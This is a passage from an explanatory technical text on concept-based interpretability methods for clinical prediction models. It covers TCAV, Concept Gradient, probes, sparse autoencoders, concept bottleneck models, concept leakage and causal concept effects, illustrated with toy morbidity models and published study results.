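Crabbé and van der Schaar also tried their method on tabular data. They trained a network to predict death from prostate cancer in 171,942 men, using age, a blood test, the clinical stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour's cells look. Doctors combine the two Gleason scores into a grade from 1 to 5, which was not one of the network's inputs. For each grade, a classifier trained on the network's activations for 500 patients could tell with 90% to 100% accuracy whether a man had that grade. The network also associated higher grades with higher mortality.

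They conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. The accuracies are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the grade is a composite concept. A layer that merely passes along the two Gleason scores contains everything a classifier needs to predict the grade. It would be useful to compare the accuracy of the same classifier on the five input columns. If that were just as high, the activations would add no evidence that the network had rediscovered the system.

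### When TCAV cannot tell two models apart

The same problem arises with morbidity, the index m = a + s + t. Models A, B and C are no use here because they jump from one fixed output to another, so their slopes are zero almost everywhere. This example instead uses two invented models, D, which outputs m², and E, which outputs 36t. For the 70-year-old with a = 3, s = 2 and t = 1, both output 36.

Suppose each model is a network with a layer that carries a, s and t forward unchanged. Given suitable examples of high and low morbidity, a probe could find the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 in either network and read morbidity from it perfectly. The slopes of the output are (12, 12, 12) in model D and (0, 0, 36) in model E. Along the morbidity direction, both give S = 36/√3, or about 20.8. S is positive for every patient with a morbidity above zero, so both models get a TCAV score of 1 on any group of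 such patients, even though model E does not use age or sick days.

### Concept Gradient

*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses the more exact question of how much the output changes per unit of the concept. The method works with any differentiable concept function g, so an analyst can supply a formula such as the morbidity index without collecting examples.

The derivation is short if the model's output depends on the concept alone. Then f(x) = h(g(x)) for some function h, and the unknown quantity is the slope of h. By the chain rule,

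∇f = h′(g) ∇g.

Taking the product of both sides with ∇g gives ∇g · ∇f = h′(g) ‖∇g‖², where ‖∇g‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of g. Dividing by ‖∇g‖² gives the concept gradient:

CG = ∇g · ∇f / ‖∇g‖².

In model D, h(m) = m², whose slope at m = 6 is 12. The formula gives the same answer, (12 + 12 + 12)/3 = 12.

For most models there is no such function h, because patients with the same morbidity can get different outputs. The formula still returns a number, but that number depends on an assumption about how morbidity increases. For example, adding ten years of age, ten sick days or one therapy would each raise it by one unit. With several concepts, ∇g becomes a matrix, and Bai and colleagues replace the fraction with the matrix's pseudo-inverse, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. For one concept, this amounts to choosing the shortest step in input space that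 raises the concept by one unit.

For morbidity, the shortest step adds one third to each of a, s and t, which means 3⅓ years of age, 3⅓ sick days and a third of a therapy. No patient becomes sicker in exactly this way. Choosing the shortest step is a mathematical convention, and it doesn't account for how the three columns change together in real patients.

### Two models with a concept gradient of 12

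The concept gradient alone does not distinguish model D from model E, since (0 + 0 + 36)/3 is also 12. The derivation suggests a further check, which is not part of Bai and colleagues' method. If the output depends on morbidity alone, ∇f must equal CG × ∇g. Subtracting CG × ∇g from ∇f leaves a remainder that shows how the output responds to changes that do not affect morbidity.

| | Model D: m² | Model E: 36t |
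|---|---|---|
| Output for the 70-year-old | 36 | 36 |
| Slopes for a, s and t | (12, 12, 12) | (0, 0, 36) |
| Concept gradient | 12 | 12 |
| Remainder, ∇f − CG × ∇g | (0, 0, 0) | (−12, −12, 24) |
| Concept gradient with sick days counted in days | 12 | 17.9 |

The remainder for model E means that replacing some age or sick days with therapies raises its output even when morbidity does not change. Only model D depends on morbidity alone.

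The analyst has to calculate the remainder for many patients, because a remainder of zero for a single patient is not enough to establish this claim, while a single remainder clearly different from zero refutes it. For example, a model that outputs 2a² + 3s² + 6t² also returns 36 for the 70-year-old, and its slopes there are also (12, 12, 12), so its remainder for this patient is zero. But for the 80-year-old with a = 4, s = 2 and t = 0, it outputs 44, while model D still outputs 36.

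The last row of the table shows the effect of changing units. Measuring sick days in days instead of tens of days changes the slopes of g to (1, 0.1, 1) and lowers the sum of their squares from 3 to 2.01. The shortest step now adds about five years of age and half a therapy but almost no sick days. Model D's concept gradient is still 12, because every way of raising morbidity has the same effect on its output. Model E's rises to about 17.9 (36/2.01), or to 35.3 if age is also measured in years. None of these changes affects any patient's predicted risk. Whether the remainder is zero does not depend on the units either, so it is a safer basis for a conclusion than the size of the concept gradient.

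Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how the inputs are represented, and they leave fixing this weakness to future work. The choice of layer therefore also affects the results, because each layer represents the same patient with different numbers. They recommend using the latest layer from which a model can still predict the concept well.

### Learned concept functions

Without a formula, g must be learned from labelled examples. Bai and colleagues make a copy of the network and continue training it to predict the concept instead of the original outcome. Starting from the same network helps because the two models tend to use the inputs in similar ways. In one comparison on bird photographs, the 30 highest-scoring concepts included 87% of the relevant ones when the two networks had the same design, but only 54% when the concept network had a different design.

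With the best choice of layer, the figure for the same original network was 98%, compared with 73% for TCAV. The "relevant" concepts in this test were the attributes that each bird had, such as the colour of its wings. A method therefore gets a high figure by giving high scores to attributes present in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

An artificial test with a known answer is more convincing. Bai and colleagues made the outcome a weighted sum of two concepts, each a sine wave of one input, and compared the estimated weights with the true ones. Concept Gradient's average squared error was about a tenth of the lowest error from concept activation vectors, which cannot represent a curve well.

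When the concept function is linear, TCAV's sensitivity S and the concept gradient CG have the same sign and differ only in scale. But the scale can affect comparisons between inputs. In one constructed network, the output is 0.1 times one input plus 1 times another, but an inner layer shrinks the first input by a factor of 100. Measured at that layer, the TCAV sensitivities are 10 and 1, so the weaker input seems more important. The concept gradients are 0.1 and 1, which match the inputs' weights in the output. Bai and colleagues found little difference of this kind in networks trained on real images.

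Analysing several concepts together can also give confusing results. Suppose the output is x₀ + x₁, the first concept is x₀, and the second is x₀ + 0.1x₁. The concepts have gradients of 1 and about 1.1 when analysed separately, but −9 and 10 when analysed together, because the output equals −9 times the first concept plus 10 times the second. Both answers are mathematically correct, but a doctor who learned that kidney failure had a score of −9 would probably draw the wrong conclusion. On the bird photographs, scoring the concepts together reduced the share of relevant concepts in the top 30 from 98% to 31%, and the team recommends scoring them one at a time.

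### Complications after a heart attack

Bai and colleagues also applied their method to a table of medical data on 1,700 heart-attack patients. The 112 inputs were measurements at admission and facts from the patients' medical histories. One network predicted death, and the concepts were 11 complications that patients may develop after a heart attack. The researchers trained a model for each complication to predict it from the same 112 inputs. The complications were thus latent concepts at admission.

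The team compared the scores with published descriptions of how dangerous each complication is.

| Complication | Concept gradient | Risk of death according to the cited literature |
|---|---|---|
| Another heart attack | 3.47 | Causes the most deaths when the heart already pumps poorly |
| Chronic heart failure | 3.27 | About 40% a year in severe cases |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2.29 | 1.5 times higher in men, 1.9 times in women |
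| Rupture of the heart muscle | 1.62 | Rare, usually fatal |
| Fluid in the lungs | 1.51 | 38–57% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 0.91 | Higher risk of dying in hospital |
| Third-degree heart block | 0.69 | No change in mortality over the study period |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.51 | Depends on the underlying heart disease |
| Dressler syndrome | 0.32 | Good prognosis |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 0.24 | Usually not life-threatening |
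| Angina after the heart attack | −1.40 | Only weakly associated with cardiovascular death |

The overall order is plausible, with serious complications near the top and mild ones near the bottom. But rupture of the heart muscle, for example, is usually fatal and scores lower than atrial fibrillation, which less than doubles the risk of death. The evidence on heart block describes a trend over time and does not indicate how dangerous the condition is.

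More generally, agreement with the literature would show that the scores match medical knowledge, but the scores are meant to describe the network. If the network had learned something medically wrong, a faithful explanation would disagree with the literature. The scores also depend on the 11 concept models. Bai and colleagues stress elsewhere that an explanation is only as good as its concept model, but they do not report the models' accuracy for this experiment, and rare complications are difficult to predict from 1,700 patients. Because the formula divides by the squared slopes of g, a concept model that barely responds to the inputs can even produce a large score.

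### Faster vectors and steadier scores

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes concept vectors faster by replacing the linear classifier with simple averages. It takes the mean activations of the concept's examples and subtracts the mean of all examples, including the random ones. The resulting vector points from the overall centre towards the concept. On a range of image networks, this method was 46 times faster on average, which matters when a layer has a million activations and the test requires hundreds of vectors.

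FastCAV's directions were similar to the usual classifier's, with cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90 in the networks where both methods finished in time. They also changed less from one random comparison set to another. On a network for chest X-rays, with concepts from radiologists' reports, FastCAV took 0.006 seconds to find each direction and the classifier took 0.44, and both methods were right about 72% of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for "dumbbell".

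A difference between averages includes every way the two groups differ. If the frail patients are on average 15 years older than the comparison patients, the vector for "frailty" will partly represent age. Greater stability does not remove this error, so careful matching, like that of Mincu and colleagues, remains just as important.

The TCAV score itself is unstable for a concept with almost no influence because it counts signs, as *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out. The concept's estimated sensitivity will be slightly above zero with one set of examples and slightly below zero with another. More examples make the estimate more precise, but if the true value is zero, the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

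The paper replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(S/τ), where S is the sensitivity, τ is how much it typically varies when the analyst draws new examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of zero now counts as 0.5, one of τ/10 counts as 0.54, and one of 3τ counts as 0.999. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

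Schnoor and colleagues also advise computing one vector from all the examples, instead of the usual practice of dividing them into batches, computing a vector for each and averaging the scores. If the true sensitivity is twice the typical error of an estimate from all the examples, the estimated sign is correct 98% of the time. With four batches, the typical error for each vector doubles, and each sign is correct only 84% of the time. Averaging the four scores makes the result steadier but leaves it closer to 0.5 than it should be.

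The new score still doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough examples, τ becomes so small that even a trivial sensitivity counts as nearly 1. A doctor who wants to know how much kidney failure matters would need the sensitivities themselves.

### Probes that learn something else

A steady score is of little use if the vector represents the wrong concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found in *Probing the Probes* that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its vector represents the right one. They trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "building", in a standard image network. For each concept, they then collected photographs that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe with these mistakes as the positive examples, so it never received an example of the concept.

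On real examples, the normal probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained on mistakes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". The mistakes presumably included scenes where a horse would be likely, such as fields and fences. A large part of what the normal probes learned therefore seems to be the concept's usual surroundings.

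Accuracy on the training examples was even less informative. There were 100 examples and many more activations, so for each of the 148 concepts, a flat boundary could perfectly separate the examples with the concept from those without it.

In a hospital, a delirium probe might similarly have learned mainly to recognise ventilated patients. It would look accurate on a test set where most delirious patients are also on ventilators. For images, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose checking which part of the picture the probe responds to. This isn't possible with tabular data, but an analyst could test the probe separately on delirious patients without a ventilator and on ventilated patients without delirium. This checks only what the vector represents, and causal tests are also needed to find out whether the concept affects the prediction.

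### Concepts in single neurons

An analyst can also ask whether the activations of individual neurons correspond to concepts, instead of looking for a direction. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) did this for TabPFN, a network designed to make predictions from tables. TabPFN predicted hospital admission, transfer to intensive care and death from emergency-department records with 64 features. The concepts were diagnosis codes at three levels of detail, such as circulatory diseases in general and heart failure in particular.

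They calculated two numbers for each neuron-concept pair. Saliency measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information the neuron's activation gives about whether a patient has the diagnosis. Selectivity is the saliency divided by the sum of the neuron's saliencies for all the concepts. A neuron that responds equally to 24 diagnoses has a selectivity of 1/24 for each. To exclude chance findings, the team shuffled the diagnoses among patients and checked how often the shuffled data gave equally high values.

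Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed this test. They included neurons associated with heart failure, depression, cancer, and disorders of fluid and salt balance. One neuron near the end of the network was associated with circulatory diseases, and its activation was closely related to the columns for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure. Knauer and colleagues interpret this as the network combining related columns into a broader concept.

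Both numbers measure association, so the result is easy to overstate. A neuron may respond to depression without affecting the predicted risk, and a neuron in an early layer may mostly repeat an input column. Selectivity also depends on the list of concepts, so adding more diagnoses lowers it even though the neuron has not changed.

The network may represent many concepts even though only a small share of its neurons are specialised, because a concept may be spread over many neurons, as TCAV assumes. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Some researchers therefore suspect that networks store many more concepts than they have neurons.

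### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are designed for this situation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of just a few of them:

h ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_K w_K,

where h is the list of activations, w₁ to w_K are the directions in the dictionary, and nearly all of the strengths z₁ to z_K are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and limits how many entries can be active at once. Nobody supplies concepts or labelled examples beforehand, so the usual order is reversed. The method first finds directions, and someone then has to work out what they mean.

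In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) applied this to language models that read the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The models predicted death within 30 days, which occurred after about 1,830 of 49,832 stays. Mu and Chen trained autoencoders on 200,000 clinical notes, using a dictionary of 8,192 entries, of which 64 could be active for each token (a word or part of a word).

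To name the entries, they gave another language model the passages where each entry was most active. That model wrote a short description, classified the entry as medically relevant or as an artefact such as a template or a line of separators, and generated search terms. It then selected a diagnosis code from search results in the official catalogue, so it could not make up codes.

Mu and Chen used the labels to change the prediction model as well as to explain it. During further training, they subtracted the contribution of every entry labelled as an artefact, so that the model could not learn to rely on the artefact through that direction. They report that the models predicted better than they did with ordinary training. For a hospital that wants to explain a model already in use, this method has the same drawback as adding a morbidity column and retraining, because the explanation describes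 the new model.

Their way of scoring the entries does not require any retraining, however. The contribution of entry j to one prediction is

A_j = sum over all tokens of z_j × (∇s · w_j),

where s is the model's output before its conversion into a probability. The part in brackets is the same directional derivative as in TCAV, with a direction from the dictionary in place of one learned from examples. Multiplying it by z_j takes into account how active the entry is in this particular note. The formula is only an approximation, so Mu and Chen compared it with the effect of actually removing each entry. On 30 notes, the two rankings were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.976.

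This is good evidence that the scores describe each direction's effect on the model's output, but not that the labels are right. A label that fits the passages that activate a direction most strongly may not fit those that activate it more weakly. The language model that wrote the label could also be wrong in the same way as a probe that learned a horse's surroundings instead of the horse.

Finding directions without labels can uncover concepts that no doctor would have thought to test, including faults such as a reliance on templates. It is less suited to questions about a particular concept, because the dictionary may have separate entries for kidney failure, pneumonia and falls but none for overall morbidity. An analyst could add up the contributions of the entries that seem to describe illness, but choosing and weighting those entries would again define morbidity, and someone would have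 to justify that definition.

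## Clinical models built to predict through concepts

A hospital that has not yet settled on a model doesn't have to search a finished network for morbidity or kidney failure. Its developers can train a model that predicts the concepts first and then calculates the outcome from them alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for neural networks. The model has the form

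ŷ = f(g(x)),

where x is the patient's features, g is the concept function, and f is an outcome layer that turns the concept values into a prediction ŷ. The concepts form a bottleneck because f never receives x.

Model A fits this form. Its g adds a, s and t to give morbidity, m, and its f outputs 12 if m ≥ 6 and 0 otherwise. Any model whose only concept is m therefore depends on morbidity as such. In practice, developers usually want several concepts and learn both g and f from data.

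### Training the two parts

Training requires the features x, the outcome y and concept labels c for every case. Let L_C measure the error in the predicted concepts and L_Y the error in the predicted outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- **Independent:** g learns to minimise L_C(g(x), c), and f separately learns to minimise L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concept values.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's predictions by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
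- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

These models were tested on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the outcome was the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the concepts were ten signs that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. For the birds, the outcome was one of 200 species, and the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

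| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, probably because radiologists use these signs to assign the grade. It did reduce accuracy on the bird task. The concepts could also be read more accurately from a bottleneck model than from an ordinary network. On the knee task, probes on the ordinary network had a typical error of 0.68 in the concept values, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

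### Correcting a concept

A clinician who disagrees with a predicted concept can replace its value and run f again. For the retired 70-year-old with no recorded sick days, morbidity was 4 and model A's output was 0. A doctor who knows this patient was too ill for normal activities on 20 days can raise morbidity from 4 to 6, which changes the output to 12.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint model, corrections slightly increased the error. That model's concept values no longer matched the true ones closely, so its outcome layer had not learned to use true values.

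Correcting only some of several related concepts can also make a model's predictions worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a bottleneck model that assesses how glioblastoma, a brain cancer, responds to treatment. Its predictions improved steeply when the researchers corrected the most influential concepts first. When they corrected concepts in random order, correcting more than two made the predictions worse than correcting none. The concepts include tumour measurements, percentage changes calculated from them and flags for changes that pass a threshold, so a partial correction can leave the values inconsistent.

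### Organ failure as the intermediate layer

Software can calculate the concept labels if a published formula exists for them. Kumar, Kannampallil and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Longitudinal Clinical Outcomes Using Domain-Knowledge Driven Intermediate Concepts*, predicted deaths in intensive care through the six organ scores that make up SOFA. Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe the design and results in more detail in an earlier paper, *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*.

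The data were about 22,900 stays of more than 48 hours at a Boston hospital, and 2,043 of the patients (8.9%) died there. The features were 24 fixed facts, such as age and admission diagnosis, and 87 hourly series of laboratory tests and vital signs. At each hour, the model estimated the risk of death within the next 24 hours in four steps:

1. One module fills in missing measurements, and a recurrent network condenses the record so far into a list of numbers.
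2. A concept network turns this list into six organ scores, k₁ to k₆. Each forecasts an organ's worst SOFA score over the next 24 hours, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. A relevance network turns the same list into six weights, α₁ to α₆, also between 0 and 1.
4. The predicted risk is σ(α₁k₁ + … + α₆k₆), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training minimised the sum of the error in predicting death, 10 times the error in the organ scores, and 0.001 times the error in the filled-in measurements.

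The model had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.909 for the same network without the organ scores and weights. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.676). The area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, was low for both, at 0.224 and 0.227. Adding the organ scores and weights therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, although the comparison included only one ordinary model.

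For one patient, who died 80 hours after admission, the model gave the liver the highest weight for the first 20 hours, followed by the kidneys. As the predicted risk rose, the weights for the lungs and brain also increased. A doctor can follow this account more easily than scores for 111 features.

However, the weights come from the whole record, so this is not a strict bottleneck. If all six organ scores are 0.5, the sum in step 4 can be anything from 0 to 3, and the formula gives a risk between 0.50 and 0.95 depending on the weights. The surrogate that Bento and colleagues built for fraud detection has the same weakness. (As printed, the formula can never give a risk below 0.5, so the working model presumably also subtracts a constant.)

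Kumar and colleagues checked the weights by removing one concept at a time and comparing its weight with the resulting drop in the predicted probability. They conclude that the weights indicate the concepts' true importance. But removing an organ score also removes its weight, αk, from the sum, so a larger weight produces a larger drop almost automatically.

### Concepts rated by a language model

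No standard formula converts a week of phone and smartwatch data into a rating of someone's sleep or daily routine, and having experts label every week would be expensive. Wang, Azimi and colleagues (2026) obtained the labels from a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, in *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration*.

The main dataset came from 21 students who wore a ring and a smartwatch and used a phone app. The task was to predict, from seven days of data with 43 features per day, whether a student's negative mood on the last day was high for that student. The dataset had 930 examples for training, 391 for validation and 395 for testing.

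For each training example, software tabulated how the student's week compared with their previous 28 days. The language model received this table without the outcome and rated how abnormal the week was, from 0 to 1, on five concepts: sleep, amount of activity, regularity of activity, heart regulation and stress, and surroundings. It also had to cite entries in the table as evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the model three times, used the median rating as the label, and gave the label more weight in training when the three runs agreed. A smaller network then learned to predict both the mood and the ratings from the sensor data, so the language model was not needed after training.

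A second dataset covered 28 students and had only 77 test examples. The task was to predict whether a weekly questionnaire would show depressive symptoms.

| Source of the concept labels | AUC for negative mood | AUC for depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.883 | 0.831 |
| Statistical anomaly detector | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| No concepts | 0.875 | 0.813 |

The language model's labels did better than the anomaly detector's on mood but not on depressive symptoms. Their advantage over a network without concepts was small enough on both tasks that it could be due to chance. At the threshold used for classification, the concept-trained network found 90% of the high-negative-mood cases instead of 78%, but a larger share of the cases it flagged were false positives.

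The ratings also explain less than they appear to, because the network calculates them alongside the outcome and does not use them to predict it. For one week, the predicted probability of high negative mood was 1.000 and the sleep rating was 0.71. Changing that rating to 0 would leave the prediction at 1.000. Koh and colleagues set aside such designs because they do not allow corrections. Agreement between runs shows only that the language model is consistent, and an expert might rate the same week differently.

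### Questions that clinicians can answer themselves

In HACHI, a system by Feng and colleagues, clinicians revise a language model's yes-or-no questions. The system produces a strict bottleneck, a logistic regression that uses only the answers to make its prediction. In each round, the language model extracts key phrases from the clinical notes, and a statistical model finds those most associated with the outcome. The language model then proposes candidate questions and answers them for every patient. The system goes through the existing questions one at a time and replaces a question if a candidate improves the AUC on patients held back from training.

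For brain injury in children, HACHI's final model uses loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. Its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 on the same notes for PECARN, the most widely used rule for this decision. PECARN is designed to miss very few injuries, so the team also compared the two at similar detection rates. HACHI detected 91% of the injuries and correctly cleared 81% of the uninjured children, while PECARN detected 94% and cleared 56%.

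Corrections are simple in this model. Loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58, so changing its answer from yes to no divides the odds of injury by about five. A predicted risk of 50% would fall to 17%.

The team also predicted kidney injury in the week after general surgery, using notes written before the operation. They sampled 800 patients who developed it and 800 who did not, and allowed ten questions.

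| Round | Main change | AUC | AUC on later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions about the patient only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Added the type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | More precise wording, and drugs considered | 0.73 | 0.76 |

An existing formula for the same task reached 0.64 to 0.66, and 0.67 on the later patients. The clinicians' advice to include surgery made the largest difference. The gain from the third round did not carry over to the later patients. Each round took the team one to two hours. Kidney injury follows 2% to 25% of operations, compared with half in this sample, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the predicted risks before using them.

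### A morbidity value that also carries age

Even when f receives only the concepts, their values can contain information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the outcome to predict is 2a, which depends on age alone, and morbidity is the only concept. Suppose also that all patients are at least 40 and that ages and sick days are multiples of ten, so that morbidity is a whole number. The concept function could then learn to output m + a/100, and the outcome layer could learn to multiply the part after the decimal point by 200.

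| Patient | True morbidity | Value passed to f | Value on the doctor's screen | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, 20 sick days, 1 therapy | 6 | 6.03 | 6 | 6 |
| Aged 50, 30 sick days, 2 therapies | 6 | 6.01 | 6 | 2 |

The model predicts both the concepts and the outcomes almost perfectly, but it uses only age. Corrections also stop making sense. If the doctor confirms the 70-year-old's morbidity by entering exactly 6, this erases the hidden age and the output drops from 6 to 0.

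A real network would not learn a code this simple, but training does reward it for storing useful extra information in the concept values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, with tumour grade as a concept. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts records. The model may therefore encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

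### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the outcome than the true concept does. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the score for one concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

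For example, suppose the two patients in the table are equally common and only the older one dies. True morbidity is 6 for both, so it can't help predict who dies, and I(c, y) = 0. The values of ĉ are 6.03 and 6.01, which is enough to tell the two patients apart, so I(ĉ, y) = H(y) and the score is at its maximum of 1.

Parisini and colleagues found that this score and a similar one for leakage between concepts predicted well how models respond to corrections. A low score is not enough to show that a model is sound, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers. A third design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

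*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training cases and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about any individual case, so if the retrained model still predicts outcomes well, it must be getting that information some other way. The paper also replaces the model's predicted concept values with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the outcome layer was relying on something besides the concepts.

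The simplest remedy for leakage is to train g and f independently and pass on only yes-or-no values, or whole numbers in the morbidity example, where rounding 6.03 to 6 removes the age. HACHI's yes-or-no answers also can't carry extra information in decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) regards rounding as an ad hoc fix and discusses a more general principle, the information bottleneck, under which a representation should keep everything relevant to the concept and nothing else. Parisini and colleagues also identify another cause of leakage, giving concept accuracy too little weight, which a larger λ in joint training would address.

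However, rounding a concept's predicted value to 0 or 1 does not guarantee that the concept has the right meaning. A delirium predictor that mainly recognises ventilated patients still passes on information about ventilation after rounding.

### Missing concepts and missing labels

Blocking leakage reduces accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. If a model without leakage predicts the side effects of chemotherapy through morbidity alone, it cannot use a DPYD test result, even if the table has a column for it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete lists are normal and that some leakage is therefore often necessary. In a test on bird photographs, removing concepts harmed models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, more than it harmed other models. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models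 to predict well even after a user has corrected all the concepts, so that the models can use "benign" leakage without making corrections useless.

Espinosa Zarlenga also replies to the objection that leakage makes a model harder to interpret, arguing that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This reply is less convincing, because in a strict bottleneck model f receives only the concepts, so they account for the whole step from concepts to prediction, however inaccurate the prediction is. They fail to explain the patient's actual outcome. A hospital that mainly wants accurate predictions and useful corrections could reasonably accept benign leakage, but a doctor who asks whether the prediction depends on morbidity would no longer get a clear answer.

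The other main drawback is the work of labelling concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that good concepts can partly offset this work by reducing the data needed, since their sequential knee model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) avoid concept labels by generating many models with different concepts, discarding the inaccurate ones and offering an expert a varied selection of the rest. On intensive-care data, 20 proposals included four of five known concepts, missing only the one for low or high blood pressure. These concepts were only thresholds on single vital signs, so the test doesn't show that the method would find something like frailty.

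### Making a trained model correctable

A new bottleneck model reveals nothing about the model a hospital already uses. Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a middle course that starts from an existing network and a smaller set of cases with concept labels:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z in one layer.
2. When a user supplies corrected concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that minimise λL(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term makes the probe's reading match the correction, and the second keeps the activations close to the original ones.
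3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get a new prediction.
4. If corrections have too little effect, fine-tune the layers after z to predict the outcome accurately from the edited activations.

They tested this on two collections of chest X-rays, where the outcome was whether the X-ray showed any abnormality and the concepts were 13 specific findings. Without fine-tuning, corrections did not improve the predictions in either collection. After fine-tuning, corrections improved the predictions, and the networks were also more accurate before any correction.

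| AUC without corrections | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.786 | 0.765 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.819 | 0.808 |

The failure before fine-tuning is ambiguous evidence about the original network. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that the network may not have relied strongly on these findings. The probe may also have represented them poorly, since its average AUC for the concepts in CheXpert was only 0.67. The success after fine-tuning doesn't resolve this ambiguity because fine-tuning, like any retraining, changes the network.

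## Does the concept drive the prediction or only accompany it?

Model E outputs 36t, so it uses only the number of therapies, t, although a probe could read morbidity perfectly from one of its layers. Its output also tends to rise with morbidity because sicker patients usually have more therapies.

Someone who reports that a model "uses morbidity" might mean that a probe can detect morbidity in its activations, that morbidity correlates with the output, or that changing morbidity would change the output. An analyst can support the first two claims with unaltered patient data. The third claim is that morbidity drives the prediction, and testing it requires an intervention.

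### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned the third claim into a number. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0),

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)],

where f(x) is the model's output, E is the average over cases, and do(C = 1) means that someone makes the concept present and leaves all other concepts as they were. Without the "do", the formula would compare cases that already have the concept with cases that don't, and the difference would include everything else that separates the two groups. Confounding is the name for this problem when a third factor makes the concept and the output vary together.

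The researchers trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and red was more common in one orientation than in the other. The researchers could recolour any bar and run the network again, so they knew the true effect of colour on its predictions.

| Red among horizontal and vertical bars | True effect of colour | Estimate from generated images | Difference in average output | TCAV score |
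|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignores colour, but red bars still get a higher average output for "horizontal" because more of them are horizontal. In another dataset, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The true effect of colour was again zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so tiny sensitivities can produce a score of 1.0, but few readers would expect that score when the true effect is zero.

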